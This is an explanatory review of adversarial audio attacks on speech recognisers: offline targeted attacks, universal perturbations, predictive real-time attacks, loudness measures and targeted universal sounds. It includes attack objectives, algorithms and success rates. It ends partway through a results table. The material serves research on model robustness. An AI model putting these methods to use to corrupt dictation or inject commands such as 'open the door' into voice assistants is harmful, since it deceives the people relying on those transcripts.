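# Universal and real-time predictive adversarial perturbations for speech recognition

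## Why is attacking speech one utterance at a time impractical?

A speech recogniser turns audio into text. An adversarial perturbation is a sound optimised so that, when it accompanies speech, the recogniser transcribes the speech incorrectly while people still understand the speaker. The first attacks that could make a neural recogniser output any phrase the attacker chose appeared in 2018, but the attacker had to compute a new perturbation offline for each recording, using the whole recording. This works for a song or podcast that the attacker can alter before anyone plays it, but not for a live conversation, because the attacker doesn't have the whole recording until the conversation is over.

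Two lines of research try to avoid this problem. A universal perturbation is a single sound, computed once, that is meant to work on any utterance. In a predictive attack, the attacker's software records the speech so far and computes a perturbation for speech still to come. The attacker in a live attack might be an intruder who wants to corrupt someone's dictation or insert a false decision into the minutes of a meeting, or someone who wants to talk at home without a nearby device transcribing the conversation. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021), the first predictive attack on full sentences, was designed to protect this kind of privacy.

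### From sound to text

A microphone delivers audio as a sequence of numbers, usually 16,000 per second, each measuring the air pressure at one moment. DeepSpeech, the open recogniser used in much of the early work, moves along this sequence 320 samples at a time, which gives 50 frames per second. It summarises each frame as a short list of numbers describing how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies, weighted roughly as the ear weights them. A neural network then processes the frames in order and, for each one, outputs a probability for every letter, the space, and a "blank" symbol.

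Every step in this chain is differentiable, so a white-box attacker, who has a copy of the network, can work backwards from the text and calculate how to nudge each of the 16,000 samples per second to make some other text more likely. A black-box attacker can't compute these gradients through the target recogniser and has to use another one.

People speak fewer than 50 letters a second, so the recogniser has to reduce a long sequence of frames to a short text. The three main families of recogniser do this differently.

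A CTC model (the letters stand for connectionist temporal classification, and DeepSpeech is one) assigns a symbol to each frame, merges repeated symbols, then deletes the blanks. Writing the blank as "–", the row "a a b – – b" reduces to "abb". Many different rows reduce to the same text, and the probability of a text $p$ is the sum over all of them:

$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \text{ reduces to } p} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

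Here $x$ is the audio, $\pi$ is one such row, and $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network gives to the row's symbol at frame $i$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. To produce a transcript, the recogniser either takes the most likely symbol at every frame (greedy decoding) or keeps several candidate texts and picks the best (beam search). According to the survey *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020), CTC treats the frames as independent of each other given the audio, so it doesn't model which word tends to follow which.

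An encoder-decoder model has a second network, the decoder, which writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, based on the audio and the tokens already written. The decoder can use any part of the encoded utterance, so in the standard design the encoder must process the whole utterance before decoding starts. *Exploring End-to-End Techniques for Low-Resource Speech Recognition* (2018) points out this drawback. OpenAI's Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. Some newer recognisers use a pretrained large language model as the decoder.

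A transducer, or RNN-T, keeps the blank symbol and the sum over alignments from CTC, and adds a prediction network that takes the text emitted so far as input. A small joint network combines the prediction network's output with the audio to choose the next symbol. A transducer can therefore model some of the structure of language and still emit text as the audio arrives.

### Counting the damage

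An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong text. A targeted attack has to produce one particular text, chosen beforehand, which is much harder.

Two error rates measure how wrong a transcript is. The word error rate is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the correct text into the recogniser's text, divided by the number of words in the correct text. The character error rate is the same calculation on characters.

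If an untargeted attack turns "follow the instructions here" into "fallow the instruction hear", three of the four words are wrong, so the word error rate is 75%. But only 4 character edits separate the two, out of 28 characters, so the character error rate is 14%, and any reader could guess the original. If a targeted attack instead turns the sentence into "the shop is closed on mondays", a pairing from *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (Dörr, Markert et al., 2020), the change takes at least 6 word edits (deleting "follow", substituting two words and inserting three). The word error rate is then 150%, because the original has only 4 words. Both error rates can exceed 100% because the recogniser can add any number of words, while the rates are divided by the length of the original.

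A success rate means little unless you know what counted as success. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues made the first universal perturbation for speech in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019). They counted an attack as successful only when the character error rate passed 50%, so the "fallow" transcript would have failed their test despite its 75% word error rate. They also compared the attacked transcript with the recogniser's transcript of the clean speech, whereas Chiquier and colleagues compared it with the correct text. Chiquier and colleagues' numbers therefore include the mistakes DeepSpeech makes even without an attack, which is 11.3% of words on their test recordings.

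The word error rate also depends on how it is averaged. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) gives two word error rates for the same attack, 35.6% and 49.6%. The lower figure is the total number of errors divided by the total number of words, so long utterances count more. The higher figure is the mean of each utterance's error rate. The perturbation lasted three seconds, which is most of a short sentence but a small part of a long one, so the short sentences raised the mean.

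### The offline attack on DeepSpeech

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the attack that later work followed. Given a recording $x$ and a target phrase $t$, it searches for the quietest perturbation $\delta$ that makes DeepSpeech transcribe $x + \delta$ as exactly $t$, with no misspellings or extra letters.

You can't run gradient descent directly on "the transcript equals $t$", since a transcript either matches or it doesn't. So they solved a softer problem:

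$$\text{minimise } \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-loss}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second shrinks as the target phrase becomes more probable, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. The cap $\tau$ limits how loud the perturbation can be relative to the speech. Once the optimiser found a perturbation that worked, Carlini and Wagner lowered the cap and resumed from there, repeating this until they could find no solution. Each run took up to 5,000 gradient steps, and every step covered the whole recording.

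The attack succeeded in all 1,000 trials, which paired each of 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection with 10 randomly chosen wrong phrases. The average perturbation was 31 decibels below the speech, which the paper compares to the gap between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. A refined loss function, which stops raising a letter's score once it is already the highest, brought the average down to 38 decibels below. These quieter perturbations were only reliable against greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript was often close to the target but not identical.

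The attack could make DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as sentences, using a perturbation 20 decibels quieter than the music. It could remove speech from the transcript entirely with a perturbation more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech, so silencing a recogniser takes a smaller perturbation than making it output chosen text. It could also embed 50 characters per second, the most that DeepSpeech can output.

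Generating one adversarial example took about an hour on a single graphics card (an NVIDIA 1080Ti), though generating ten at once cut this to a few minutes each. The examples were also fragile, because adding a little random noise to the finished file was enough to stop the recognizer from transcribing the target phrase. Perturbations built to survive such noise had to be about 10 decibels louder, and ones built to survive MP3 compression about 15 decibels louder.

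Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that their adversarial examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, though they expected someone to fix that. They also left open whether a universal perturbation exists for audio, meaning a sound that an attacker could play to make a recognizer transcribe any other waveform as a target phrase. Neekhara and colleagues found a universal perturbation a year later, but it was untargeted, so it didn't settle the harder, targeted case.

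### How loud is the perturbation?

Any attack gets easier as the perturbation gets louder, so a result is nearly meaningless without a loudness figure. The papers measure loudness in different ways.

Carlini and Wagner's $\text{dB}_x(\delta)$ is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the perturbation's largest sample divided by the speech's largest sample. The value is negative, and lower values mean a quieter perturbation. At −31 dB, the perturbation's peak is about 1/35 of the speech's peak. Chiquier and colleagues also limit the peak, but they use the plain ratio and allow no sample of the perturbation to exceed 0.008 times the largest sample of the speech. That is 20 log₁₀(0.008), or about −42 dB, on Carlini and Wagner's scale.

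Xie and colleagues instead use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares energies:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

This signal-to-noise ratio is positive, and a higher value means a quieter perturbation. They switched from a peak-based measure because the ear responds to energy, while a peak depends on one sample. A single click and three seconds of steady hiss can have the same peak. They hold every attack to 20 dB, which means the perturbation's root-mean-square amplitude (the square root of the average squared sample, a measure of typical size) is a tenth of the speech's.

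Converting between the two requires an assumption about the ratio of speech's root-mean-square level to its peak. Suppose it is 0.2. A perturbation limited to 0.008 of the speech's peak is loudest if it stays at that limit the entire time, which makes its root-mean-square level 0.008 of the speech's peak too. The ratio of the two root-mean-square levels is then 0.2 / 0.008 = 25, or about 28 dB. A perturbation that reaches the limit only occasionally carries less energy and gives a higher ratio, so 28 dB is the minimum under this assumption.

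| Measure and value | Perturbation relative to the speech | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, −31 dB (Carlini and Wagner's average) | 0.028 of the peak | at least 17 dB |
| Peak, −38 dB (their refined loss) | 0.013 of the peak | at least 24 dB |
| Peak ratio of 0.008, or −42 dB (Chiquier and colleagues) | 0.008 of the peak | at least 28 dB |
| Signal-to-noise ratio (Xie and colleagues) | 0.1 of the root-mean-square level | 20 dB |

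The right-hand column uses the same 0.2 assumption for the first three rows, so it is only a rough guide. Still, it shows that the 20 dB limit is looser than the 0.008 limit by at least 8 dB, or about two and a half times the amplitude.

### Three burdens, not one

The offline attack has three separate requirements, and faster hardware would help with only one of them, the hour of computing. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), a recent paper on short sounds played before speech, lists much the same three.

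Each new recording needs its own perturbation, which the attacker finds by solving a new optimisation problem. *ROOM* (2022), a paper on attacks under time limits, observes that standard iterative attacks assume unlimited time. Carlini and Wagner tried a single gradient step and found that it can garble a transcript but can't produce a chosen phrase, because the recogniser's response to the audio is too far from linear. Untargeted attacks need less computation but are still too slow. Chiquier and colleagues timed projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, which improves a perturbation by repeated gradient steps and clips it to the size limit after each. Computing a perturbation for two seconds of speech took at least 3.13 seconds, so the attacker falls further behind as the speaker continues.

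Even if the optimisation took no time, the attacker would still need to know the words before the speaker says them. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker who waits to hear more of an utterance has less of it left to alter, and can alter none of it after hearing it all.

Chiquier and colleagues tested PGD on DeepSpeech offline and online. Offline, with access to the entire recording, PGD raised the word error rate from 11.3% to 100.9%. Online, they ran PGD on the stretch of speech just heard and added the result to the next stretch, under the same loudness limit, and the word error rate was only 20.5%. The online test ignored PGD's computing time, so slowness can't explain the weaker result. A perturbation tuned to one stretch of speech loses most of its effect on the next.

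An offline perturbation is computed for samples at fixed positions, so it has to arrive at exactly those positions. The perturbation can shift relative to the speech, and both can shift together relative to the recogniser's frame boundaries.

Dörr and colleagues tested the frame problem on its own by adding at most 0.05 seconds of silence to the start of four adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The resulting transcripts differed from the target phrases, which were 22 to 51 characters long, by up to 30 character edits. The researchers attribute this to the optimiser overfitting to one particular division of the audio into frames. Shifting the audio by exactly 320 samples restores that division, but almost any other shift changes the contents of every frame.

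An attacker can't place a loudspeaker precisely enough to control how the perturbation lines up with the recogniser's frames. Sound travels 2.1 cm between two samples, so moving the speaker by a hand's width shifts the perturbation by several samples, and the attacker doesn't know when the recogniser started listening. The usual remedy is to shift the audio randomly during optimisation so that the perturbation can't depend on one position. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) still needs this step, and adds random amounts of silence at both ends in every iteration. But this only handles alignment with the frames. In a live attack, the timing of the perturbation relative to the speech also varies, because the speech comes from a person and the perturbation from a loudspeaker. Simulations tend to skip this difficulty by starting both signals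 on the same sample, as *AudioFool* (2023) notes.

These burdens are treated separately mainly because easing one does not necessarily ease the others. A faster computer eases only the first. A universal perturbation removes the first two, since the attacker finishes computing it before anyone speaks, but an additive one (mixed into the speech, not played before it) may still have to line up with the words. Liu and colleagues, comparing earlier attacks, class Neekhara and colleagues' attack as universal but not synchronisation-free.

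### What the attacker knows

Xie and colleagues sort attacks by how much of the utterance the attacker can use, which is more useful than sorting them by algorithm. They write the attacker's information as a function $H(x)$ of the utterance $x$, and the perturbation as whatever the attacker can compute from $H(x)$.

With *perfect information*, $H(x) = x$, so the attacker has the whole utterance and can refine the perturbation against it for as long as it takes. Carlini and Wagner's attack and offline PGD both work this way. Xie and colleagues call these attacks retroactive because the speaker has already finished by the time the optimisation ends.

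With *partial information*, the attacker can use only speech that has already been spoken. Xie and colleagues write $t_p$ for the moment when the attacker stops listening and starts to act. The cut-off makes physical sense because once the perturbation is playing, the attacker's own microphone picks it up too, and the clean speech is no longer available. After a delay $\tau$ for computing and playing the sound, the perturbation covers a window of length $\Delta$, so the attacker uses the speech up to $t_p$ to disturb the speech between $t_p + \tau$ and $t_p + \tau + \Delta$. For example, an attacker who listens for two seconds and needs half a second to respond can't disturb any speech before the 2.5-second mark.

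The cut-off limits what the attacker can hear, but the attacker can still make predictions from that sound. Neural Voice Camouflage predicts the future perturbation directly from past sound, while Xie and colleagues' own attack, the Semantic Gambit, also uses a language model to predict the next words from the transcript so far. Both count as partial-information attacks, since neither uses any sound from after $t_p$.

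With *hidden information*, $H(x)$ is empty, so the attacker knows nothing about the utterance and plays a sound prepared in advance. All universal perturbations are of this type. Delay doesn't matter because there is nothing left to compute, but the attacker has to optimise for average damage over a training set of other people's speech and can't exploit weaknesses specific to the sentence being spoken.

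## Can one fixed sound spoil the transcript of any utterance?

Image recognition researchers had found single patterns that make a classifier mislabel most photographs, which prompted the search for a universal perturbation for speech. It wasn't obvious that one could exist, since a perturbation tuned to one stretch of speech loses most of its effect on the next. In the first attempt, one nine-second sound garbled about nine in ten of DeepSpeech's transcripts, at a volume that listeners can probably hear.

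### One pattern for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, wanted a single pattern $v$ that changes the label $\hat{k}(x)$ a classifier gives to most images $x$. They wrote this as two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge q$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the size of the pattern and $q$ is the share of images it has to fool.

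Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of training images. If the pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise it computes the smallest addition that would change the label, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result to the size limit if necessary. It makes several passes because an addition that works for one image can stop the pattern from working on another. To compute each addition, the algorithm uses DeepFool, a method that treats the borders between labels as straight near the image and moves the image toward the closest one.

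A single pattern, computed from 10,000 training images and limited to changing each pixel value by at most 10, changed the network's label for 78% to 94% of unseen images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. The largest pixel value in an average image is about 250. A pattern computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, still fooled one network on more than 30% of unseen images.

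### Why a transcript is harder to attack than a label

An image classifier chooses one label, so the attacker only has to cross one decision boundary. DeepSpeech chooses a symbol 50 times a second, or 250 times in a five-second recording, and each choice has its own boundaries. Crossing one may change nothing, since the sequences "a a b" and "a b b" both reduce to "ab". Crossing a few may only produce a misspelling that any reader can correct. Because DeepFool relies on finding a single nearest boundary, Neekhara and colleagues kept the loop over the training data but replaced the DeepFool step inside it.

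Classifiers of spoken commands don't have this difficulty, because they give one label to a whole clip. *AudioFool* attacks them with DeepFool and much the same loop. Its main change is to combine the pushes from a batch of clips, with momentum, so that a push that helps only one clip has less influence.

For speech recognition, Neekhara and colleagues replaced "the label changes" with a condition on the character error rate (CER):

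$$\|v\|_\infty < \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x}\big(\text{CER}(C(x),\, C(x+v)) > t\big) \ge q$$

$C(x)$ is DeepSpeech's transcript of the clean recording, $C(x+v)$ is its transcript of the attacked one, and $t$ is 0.5. The attacker doesn't need human transcripts of the training speech, because the recogniser's own output serves as the reference.

They trained on 5,000 recordings chosen at random from Common Voice. The perturbation was 150,000 samples long, or about 9.4 seconds. They cut it to fit shorter recordings and left the rest of longer ones untouched. The algorithm runs as follows:

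1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take a recording $x_i$ and add the current $v$. If the character error rate is already above 0.5, go to the next recording.
3. Otherwise, look for a small extra perturbation $r$ that pushes the error rate of $x_i + v + r$ above 0.5.
4. Add $r$ to $v$ and clip every sample of the sum to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.
5. Keep going through the recordings until $v$ succeeds on the desired share of a separate validation set.

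The third step is the hard one. The ideal $r$ is the smallest perturbation that satisfies the error-rate condition, but the error rate is a count of edits and has no useful gradient. Neekhara and colleagues therefore minimised a smooth substitute:

$$J(r) = c\,\|r\|^2 - \text{CTC-loss}\big(x_i + v + r,\; C(x_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v+r\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

The CTC loss has a minus sign in front of it, so minimising $J$ makes the original transcript less probable, while the term $c\|r\|^2$ keeps the added sound small. Carlini and Wagner used almost the same expression with the opposite sign on the loss, to make a chosen phrase more probable. $J$ does not favour any particular wrong text, so the attack is untargeted.

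The optimiser then takes steps of a fixed size. At each step it looks only at the sign of the gradient for each audio sample and moves that sample by $\alpha = 5$ in the direction that lowers $J$:

$$r_{N+1} = \text{Clip}\big(r_N - \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla J(r_N))\big)$$

With a limit of $\epsilon = 100$, twenty steps in the same direction take a sample from zero to the edge of the allowed range. The steps stop once the recording's error rate passes 0.5. The resulting $r$ isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible, and the later clipping can undo part of it, which is another reason the loop has to revisit recordings.

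### The results on DeepSpeech

Neekhara and colleagues repeated the procedure for five size limits and tested each perturbation on recordings outside its training set. The loudness column uses Carlini and Wagner's peak-based measure.

| Size limit $\epsilon$ | Mean loudness relative to speech | Success, training recordings | Success, unseen recordings | Mean character error rate, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
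| 100 | −41.86 dB | 57.46% | 56.13% | 0.64 |
| 150 | −38.34 dB | 72.78% | 72.49% | 0.82 |
| 200 | −35.84 dB | 83.27% | 80.47% | 0.95 |
| 300 | −32.32 dB | 89.52% | 89.06% | 1.11 |
| 400 | −29.82 dB | 90.60% | 88.24% | 1.07 |

The success rates on training and unseen recordings differ by less than three percentage points in every row, so the perturbation isn't overfitted to its 5,000 training recordings. However, the algorithm uses a validation set to decide when to stop, and the unseen recordings are Common Voice's validation set. If these are the same recordings, the unseen figures slightly overstate how well the perturbation works on new recordings.

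Success stops rising at about 89%, even though the last perturbation is a third larger in amplitude than the one before. This might be the limit of what a fixed sound can do to DeepSpeech. The stopping rule might also explain it, because the loop ends once it reaches the desired share $q$, and the paper gives no value for $q$.

In a second comparison, uniform random noise with the same peak amplitude succeeded far less often than the universal perturbation. For the smallest size limit, Neekhara and colleagues report a 65% success rate for the perturbation in their text, but their table gives 56.13% on unseen recordings and 57.46% on training recordings. The table is more reliable because it reports the two sets separately and its success rates rise smoothly as the limit increases. The perturbation far outperforms random noise by either figure.

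They also varied the number of training recordings at a size limit of 200. According to the text, 1,000 recordings were enough for 80.47% success on unseen speech, but the table gives the same figure for the main run, which used 5,000. Either the extra 4,000 recordings did not change the success rate to two decimal places, or one of the figures is in the wrong place. The small gap between success on training speech and on unseen speech is consistent with the paper's broader claim that the attack needs fairly little data.

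### How can the error rate pass 100%?

At the 300 limit, the mean character error rate is 1.11, although the optimiser stops working on each recording as soon as its rate passes 0.5. The additions made for other recordings raise the rate further.

An error rate above 1 means that the attack makes DeepSpeech output extra text, because the number of edits never exceeds the length of the longer of the two texts. If the attack made DeepSpeech output nothing, the rate would be exactly 1.

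The attack failed on about 11% of the recordings in the table, so their error rates are at most 0.5. For the overall mean to reach 1.11, the other 89% must average at least 1.18. Short recordings may account for much of this high average, because a five-letter transcript that becomes twenty letters of gibberish has an error rate of at least 3. The negated CTC loss also rewards insertions as much as any other change that makes the original text improbable.

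The success rate and the mean error rate therefore measure different things, and later papers don't always report both. Liu and colleagues score the untargeted version of their attack by its average word error rate, with no success threshold, so you can't compare their results with the 89.06% success rate.

### What universality costs in loudness

The universal perturbation garbles 89% of transcripts, but the attacker can't choose the resulting text. It is about as loud as the perturbations Carlini and Wagner needed to make DeepSpeech write a chosen phrase exactly. Finding a fixed sound that also produces a chosen text is a harder problem. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes universal attacks in general as trading effectiveness on each utterance for scale.

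Neekhara and colleagues call their perturbation "quasi-imperceptible" and repeat Carlini and Wagner's comparison of −32 dB to the noise of a quiet room. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, a web page of sound examples, disputes this use of the measure. Earlier work accepted anything below −32 dB, but the page's examples are easy to hear even at low levels. The page proposes another measure, which rates a −32 dB example at only −8 dB. One likely reason is that the usual measure depends on the loudest moment of the speech, while a nine-second perturbation also plays through the pauses and quiet consonants, where little speech covers it.

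By the rough conversion used earlier, −32 dB corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 18 dB, close to the 20 dB at which Xie and colleagues tested a universal baseline on Wav2Vec 2.0, a more recent recogniser.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) reviews several universal attacks on speech recognisers that were designed to keep the perturbation small, and concludes that they still need a large one, which adds excessive noise. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested universal perturbations on networks that clean up noisy speech, and found that imperceptible ones reduced the quality of the output slightly at most. Denoisers aren't recognisers, but this result also suggests that a universal perturbation has to be audible to do much damage.

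### A single objective instead of a running total

The loop that Neekhara and colleagues borrowed is greedy. It handles one recording at a time, ignores every recording it has already fooled, and adds up the corrections. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, proposed minimising one objective over batches of recordings. For an untargeted attack on a classifier, and leaving out a change of variables that keeps the perturbed audio in its valid range, each recording contributes

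$$\text{SPL}(v) + c \cdot \max\Big\{ f_y(x+v) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x+v),\; -\kappa \Big\}$$

SPL is the perturbation's sound pressure level, 20 times the base-10 logarithm of its root-mean-square amplitude. $f_y$ is the network's score for the correct label, and the inner maximum is the best score among the wrong labels. The penalty keeps falling until a wrong label leads by $\kappa$, which was 40 in the untargeted tests. The greedy loop stops at the decision boundary, but this method pushes the training recordings well past it, so a slightly different recording is more likely to be misclassified too.

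They tested both methods on five classifiers of environmental sounds, such as gunshots, and one classifier of spoken commands. These are the untargeted results on unseen clips:

| Classifier | Greedy: success | Greedy: signal-to-noise ratio | Penalty: success | Penalty: signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 41.2% | 25.2 dB | 87.6% | 20.4 dB |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 73.7% | 22.9 dB | 85.8% | 20.6 dB |
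| ENVnet-V2 | 66.9% | 25.0 dB | 83.1% | 18.7 dB |
| SincNet | 88.6% | 24.0 dB | 91.9% | 30.0 dB |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 83.8% | 26.4 dB | 86.5% | 23.6 dB |
| SpchCMD (spoken commands) | 83.4% | 28.5 dB | 87.5% | 26.7 dB |

The penalty method has the higher success rate in all six rows, but in five of them its perturbation is also louder, so some of its advantage comes from loudness. The exception is SincNet, where its perturbation is quieter. On 1D CNN Rand, the greedy method fooled 91.1% of the training clips but only 41.2% of unseen ones, a far larger gap than Neekhara and colleagues found on DeepSpeech.

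The penalty method also works better with very little data. Trained on a single clip, it fooled 1D CNN Gamma on 69.8% of unseen clips on average, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.5 dB. Abdoli and colleagues prove that the method converges to a solution of the original problem, but a footnote limits the proof to convex problems. Attacking a neural network is not a convex problem, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

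None of these systems outputs sentences. The penalty compares the correct label with its closest competing label, but a transcript has no single competitor. The results support optimising a universal perturbation over whole batches, but they don't show how well that would work on DeepSpeech.

### Why does one sound work on so many sentences?

Neekhara and colleagues explain their result with a hypothesis from image research that universal perturbations exploit geometric correlations between a network's decision boundaries. Evidence supports this hypothesis for images.

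The smallest change that gives an image a new label points straight at the nearest boundary between labels. If these directions were unrelated across images, no single direction would work for many of them, and a universal pattern would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the network. For the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked, such noise has a norm (overall length) of about 20,000. Their universal pattern had a norm of 2,000 and fooled one network on 85% of images, while random noise of the same norm fooled it on 10%.

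They then collected the arrows for many images and found that a small number of directions accounted for most of them. A random pattern built from the 100 most important directions, again with a norm of 2,000, fooled 38% of new images. That is well above 10% but well below 85%, so these shared directions explain only part of the effect.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), from the same group, shows that if the boundaries are flat near each image and the arrows lie roughly in a space of $m$ dimensions, there is a universal perturbation whose norm grows with $\sqrt{m}$. Random noise needs a norm that grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. But $m$ turned out to be too large in deep networks to explain patterns as small as the ones the group had found.

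The explanation also needed curvature. Along some directions the boundary curls around the image, so that even a sideways step crosses it. If images share $m$ such directions with curvature of at least $\kappa$ (here a measure of bending, unrelated to Abdoli's margin), a universal perturbation exists with a norm of roughly $\kappa^{-1}/\sqrt{m} + \kappa^{-1/2}$, taking the distance to the nearest boundary as 1. A test of this used 100 images to find the most curved shared directions in a small network, then drew random patterns from those directions. The patterns fooled nearly 85% of unseen images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. This is the strongest evidence for the geometric account, because the patterns came from the geometry alone, without a search for ones that fool images.

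*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) gives a different explanation. They fed a network an image, a universal perturbation, and the sum of the two, then compared the full lists of label scores. With a targeted perturbation, the scores for the sum correlated closely with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the image. In their view, the perturbation carries features that the network recognises, and the image acts as background noise. This suggested that an attacker could train a targeted universal perturbation on unrelated images, and when they tried this, the results were comparable to those of attacks trained on the original data. The perturbation dominated less when it was untargeted, like those Neekhara and colleagues made.

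The two accounts may overlap. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, measured how a network's label scores change along the same curved directions. Moving along one such direction raised the score for "frog" almost regardless of the starting image, so the network labelled a deer with faint diamond stripes as a frog. They concluded that the network uses these directions to classify images. If so, a highly curved direction and a feature are the same thing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed making networks robust by suppressing the shared directions, but Jetley and colleagues found that a network loses some accuracy when it does so.

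The features in a universal perturbation seem to be weak, however. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained new networks on images whose only link to their labels was an added perturbation, then tested them on ordinary images with ten possible labels. Networks reached 74.5% accuracy when trained with perturbations made for individual images and 23.2% with universal ones. As the number of images each perturbation had to work on rose from one to 256, accuracy fell unevenly from 74.5% to 19.1%. Requiring a perturbation to work on many images seems to remove most of the signal that networks can learn from a perturbation made for one image.

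It is unclear how much of this carries over to speech. The nearest evidence comes from spoken commands, where a universal perturbation pushes most inputs towards one particular label, which has no equivalent in a full transcript. In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) studied why this happens, considering both geometric explanations and ones based on features in the data.

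The only support Neekhara and colleagues offer for DeepSpeech itself is a comparison with random noise, and this comparison is weaker than it looks. Uniform noise has a root-mean-square level of $1/\sqrt{3}$ of its peak, while an optimiser that moves every sample by fixed steps tends to push many samples to the limit. The universal perturbation could therefore carry up to 4.8 dB more energy than noise with the same peak. Uniform noise also spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, including high ones that DeepSpeech's ear-like weighting resolves only coarsely. Some of the gap between the perturbation and the noise may therefore come from the optimiser learning which frequencies matter, which could be tested with noise shaped like speech.

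Even a fair comparison with noise couldn't show whether a perturbation works through speech-like features or by exploiting shared decision boundaries, because a perturbation of either kind would beat noise just as easily. Yet *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) presents the DeepSpeech result as revealing weaknesses shared across the recogniser's decision boundaries. Even for classifiers, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) notes that it has been unclear how small perturbations can be common, fragile and universal at the same time.

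The error rates above 1 fit the feature account slightly better, since DeepSpeech must be writing letters that it didn't write for the clean speech. They don't prove it, because a recogniser that can no longer identify the words could also break them into extra letters. A more direct test would be to run the perturbation through DeepSpeech without any speech. If DeepSpeech wrote the same letters as in the attacked transcripts, the perturbation would be supplying its own features.

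## Can one fixed sound make a recogniser write a chosen text?

The nine-second sound that Neekhara and colleagues made causes DeepSpeech to transcribe speech wrongly, but the attacker can't choose the errors. Making a voice assistant write "open the door", or a dictation program write nothing, requires a targeted universal perturbation. Researchers have built these since 2021, with success rates ranging from zero to above 99%, depending mostly on how the recogniser's decoder works and how long the chosen text is.

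### One text for every recording

Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \ell\big(T(\delta, x),\, y'\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a recording from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $T(\delta, x)$ is that recording with the sound $\delta$ applied, and $y'$ is the chosen text. The loss $\ell$ is the one used to train the recogniser, such as the CTC loss for a CTC model. The attacker looks for one sound that makes the chosen text probable for every recording.

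An untargeted sound only has to make the correct text improbable, and it can do this differently in each recording, for example by adding stray words to one sentence and removing half the words from another. A targeted sound has to make the recogniser ignore whatever the speaker says and output the chosen phrase, and a single leftover word spoils the result. DeepSpeech makes 500 frame-by-frame choices in a ten-second recording. If each choice came out as the attacker wanted 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 500 would do so in fewer than 1% of recordings.

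A sound tuned to one recording rarely works on others. Lu and colleagues tuned one sound to each of five recordings, using an encoder-decoder model and the empty text as the target. On average, these sounds worked on 0.7% of new recordings in an easier test set and 2.7% in a harder one. A sound trained on the whole collection worked on more than 99% of both.

### Google's comparison of three recognisers

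Lu and colleagues at Google attacked a CTC model, a transducer and an encoder-decoder model called LAS ("Listen, Attend and Spell"). All three had the same encoder design but differed in how they turned the encoder's output into text. The researchers trained them on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. Without an attack, the three models got between 2.6% and 4.9% of words wrong on the easier test set and between 6.4% and 8.7% on the harder one.

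In the additive attack, the researchers mixed a four-second sound into the start of the recording. In the prepended attack, they put the sound before the recording, which left the speech itself unchanged. They optimised each sound over LibriSpeech's 281,241 training recordings. An attack succeeded only if the transcript matched the target exactly, with none of the speaker's words left in it.

The table gives success on the easier and harder test sets. Loudness is the sound's peak relative to the speech's peak, measured on the easier set.

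| Target | Recogniser | Additive: success | Additive: loudness | Prepended: success | Prepended: loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | LAS | 99.4% / 99.7% | −7.7 dB | 99.5% / 99.4% | −30.9 dB |
| Empty text | Transducer | 14.7% / 19.0% | +6.0 dB | 41.2% / 47.4% | −3.5 dB |
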